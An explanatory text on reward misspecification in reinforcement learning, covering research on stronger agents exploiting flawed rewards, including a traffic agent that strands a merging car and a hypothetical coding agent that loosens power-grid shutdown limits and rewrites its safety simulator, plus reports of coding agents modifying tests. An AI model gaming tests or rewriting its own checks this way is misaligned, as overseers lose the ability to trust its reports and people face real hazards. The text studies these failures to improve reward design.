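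Participants saw the desired behaviour before they started, so the experiments tested whether people could find weights that produce a known behaviour. A real designer often has to work out what the desired behaviour is too. The method also uses only the decisions that arise in the chosen environments. If neither town has a busy crossing, the program can't narrow the range for $c$ any further, and an interview about gambles would be more informative.

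According to Booth and colleagues, He and Dragan developed a method in 2021 that looks for environments where the current reward function would encourage the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. The method fits the procedure well because it helps the designer choose environments, each of which adds a pair of runs to the list of tests.

### Stronger agents find more errors

The comparison with a preferred run can reveal an error only after someone has thought of the bad behaviour or an agent has found it, and a weak agent may never find it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt first studied this problem systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed reward functions for an Atari game and simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. They then trained agents of different sizes on these functions and scored the agents' behaviour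 with a separate "true" reward function.

In the traffic simulation, the true aim included short journeys, but the flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 19 cars are on a motorway and one wants to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 80 km/h. If it stops on the slip road, the others continue at 90 km/h, and the average is

$$\frac{19 \times 90 + 0}{20} = 85.5 \text{ km/h}.$$

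Agents with small neural networks learned to merge smoothly, while those with larger networks learned to raise the average speed by stopping the car, which left its passengers stranded.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. It fell in three of the four cases where the training reward measured the wrong quantity, and in the one case where the training reward covered only part of the road. It fell in only one of the four cases where the training reward measured the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights. Nine hand-made examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest checking that the reward measures the right quantities before fine-tuning the weights.

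In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, so a designer who compared them on ordinary runs would have found fairly good agreement and might have stopped checking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted agent. They tested three detectors on five tasks, and each detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

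Whether one of the five cases is a failure depends on whose preferences count. Larger agents trained to give insulin reduced patients' health risk, which their reward function measured, but used more insulin. The researchers' true reward was total cost, with $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so preventing one visit justified about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents' extra insulin cost more than they saved on emergency visits. A patient who could afford the insulin might reasonably prefer the larger agents' treatment.

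*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves theorems about the worry over strong agents. An untrained agent is useless but mostly harmless, like a humanoid robot that falls over and can't get up. A highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary reward function would do much worse, because it could rearrange the world to suit that function. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

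Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information a reward function must contain about the designer's true preferences if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the threshold and $u$ is roughly the performance from pursuing an arbitrary reward function. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the largest of these chances. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward function has to identify enough safe ones for at least one to be attainable. If each has a chance $p$, the reward function has to identify about $1/p$ safe outcomes.

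If $v$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, the bracketed term is about 4, so the reward function needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures in practice. They estimate that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe reward function might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you predict the value of any other. A linear reward function assumes nearly the opposite, since a few weights determine the value of every outcome. If the operator's preferences were a weighted sum of deliveries, minutes and collisions, a few dozen bits would be enough to state the weights accurately. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that even then the requirement would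 be very large, though they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The disagreement is therefore about how simple people's preferences are over everything the agent might bring about. Three or four variables may describe those preferences fairly well for a slow robot on familiar streets, but they would leave out almost everything people care about if the agent could redesign the streets.

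Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The researchers compare this with recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work, and cite *ImpossibleBench*, a 2026 benchmark that measures how readily language models exploit test cases. The agents in those reports improved their benchmark scores without doing the work. This is the same kind of failure as the stranded car, though with much smaller consequences than a blackout.

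### How far revision can reach

A defender of the procedure can reply that it lets people find errors. When a reward function has a few named terms, anyone can work out that stopping the merging car raises the average speed and trace the fault to the choice of variable. Replacing average speed with total minutes of travel would penalize the agent for every extra minute a car spends on the slip road.

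A readable formula makes it easy to check for a possible failure, such as stopping the car, but somebody still has to think of that failure first. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, but they object that a capable agent has too many possible strategies for anyone to list and exclude in advance.

One response is to limit how strongly the agent optimises the reward. Developers can do this by stopping training early or by penalising the agent for moving far from a trusted policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, training on a reward function that contains very little information can still improve on the untrained baseline if the agent optimises it gently enough. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists for some reward function, but not where to set it. A limited agent also does less useful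 work.

The designer can also respond by revising the reward function. The main theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the designer fixes the reward function before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better, but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe. The procedure is a slow, manual form of continual updating, and it works only if people survive each mistake and notice it in time. They would survive and notice a trampled flower bed, but they may not survive a blackout caused by an agent that has also rewritten the safety tests, or notice the mistake in time.

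The designer can look for flaws in the delivery robot's reward by training a more capable agent in simulation than the one that will be deployed on the streets. If the stronger agent earns a high return in a way the operator dislikes, the designer adds that run to the test pairs and revises the reward before releasing the weaker robot. This search covers only what the simulator contains, so a simulator without flower beds would not have revealed the short cut.
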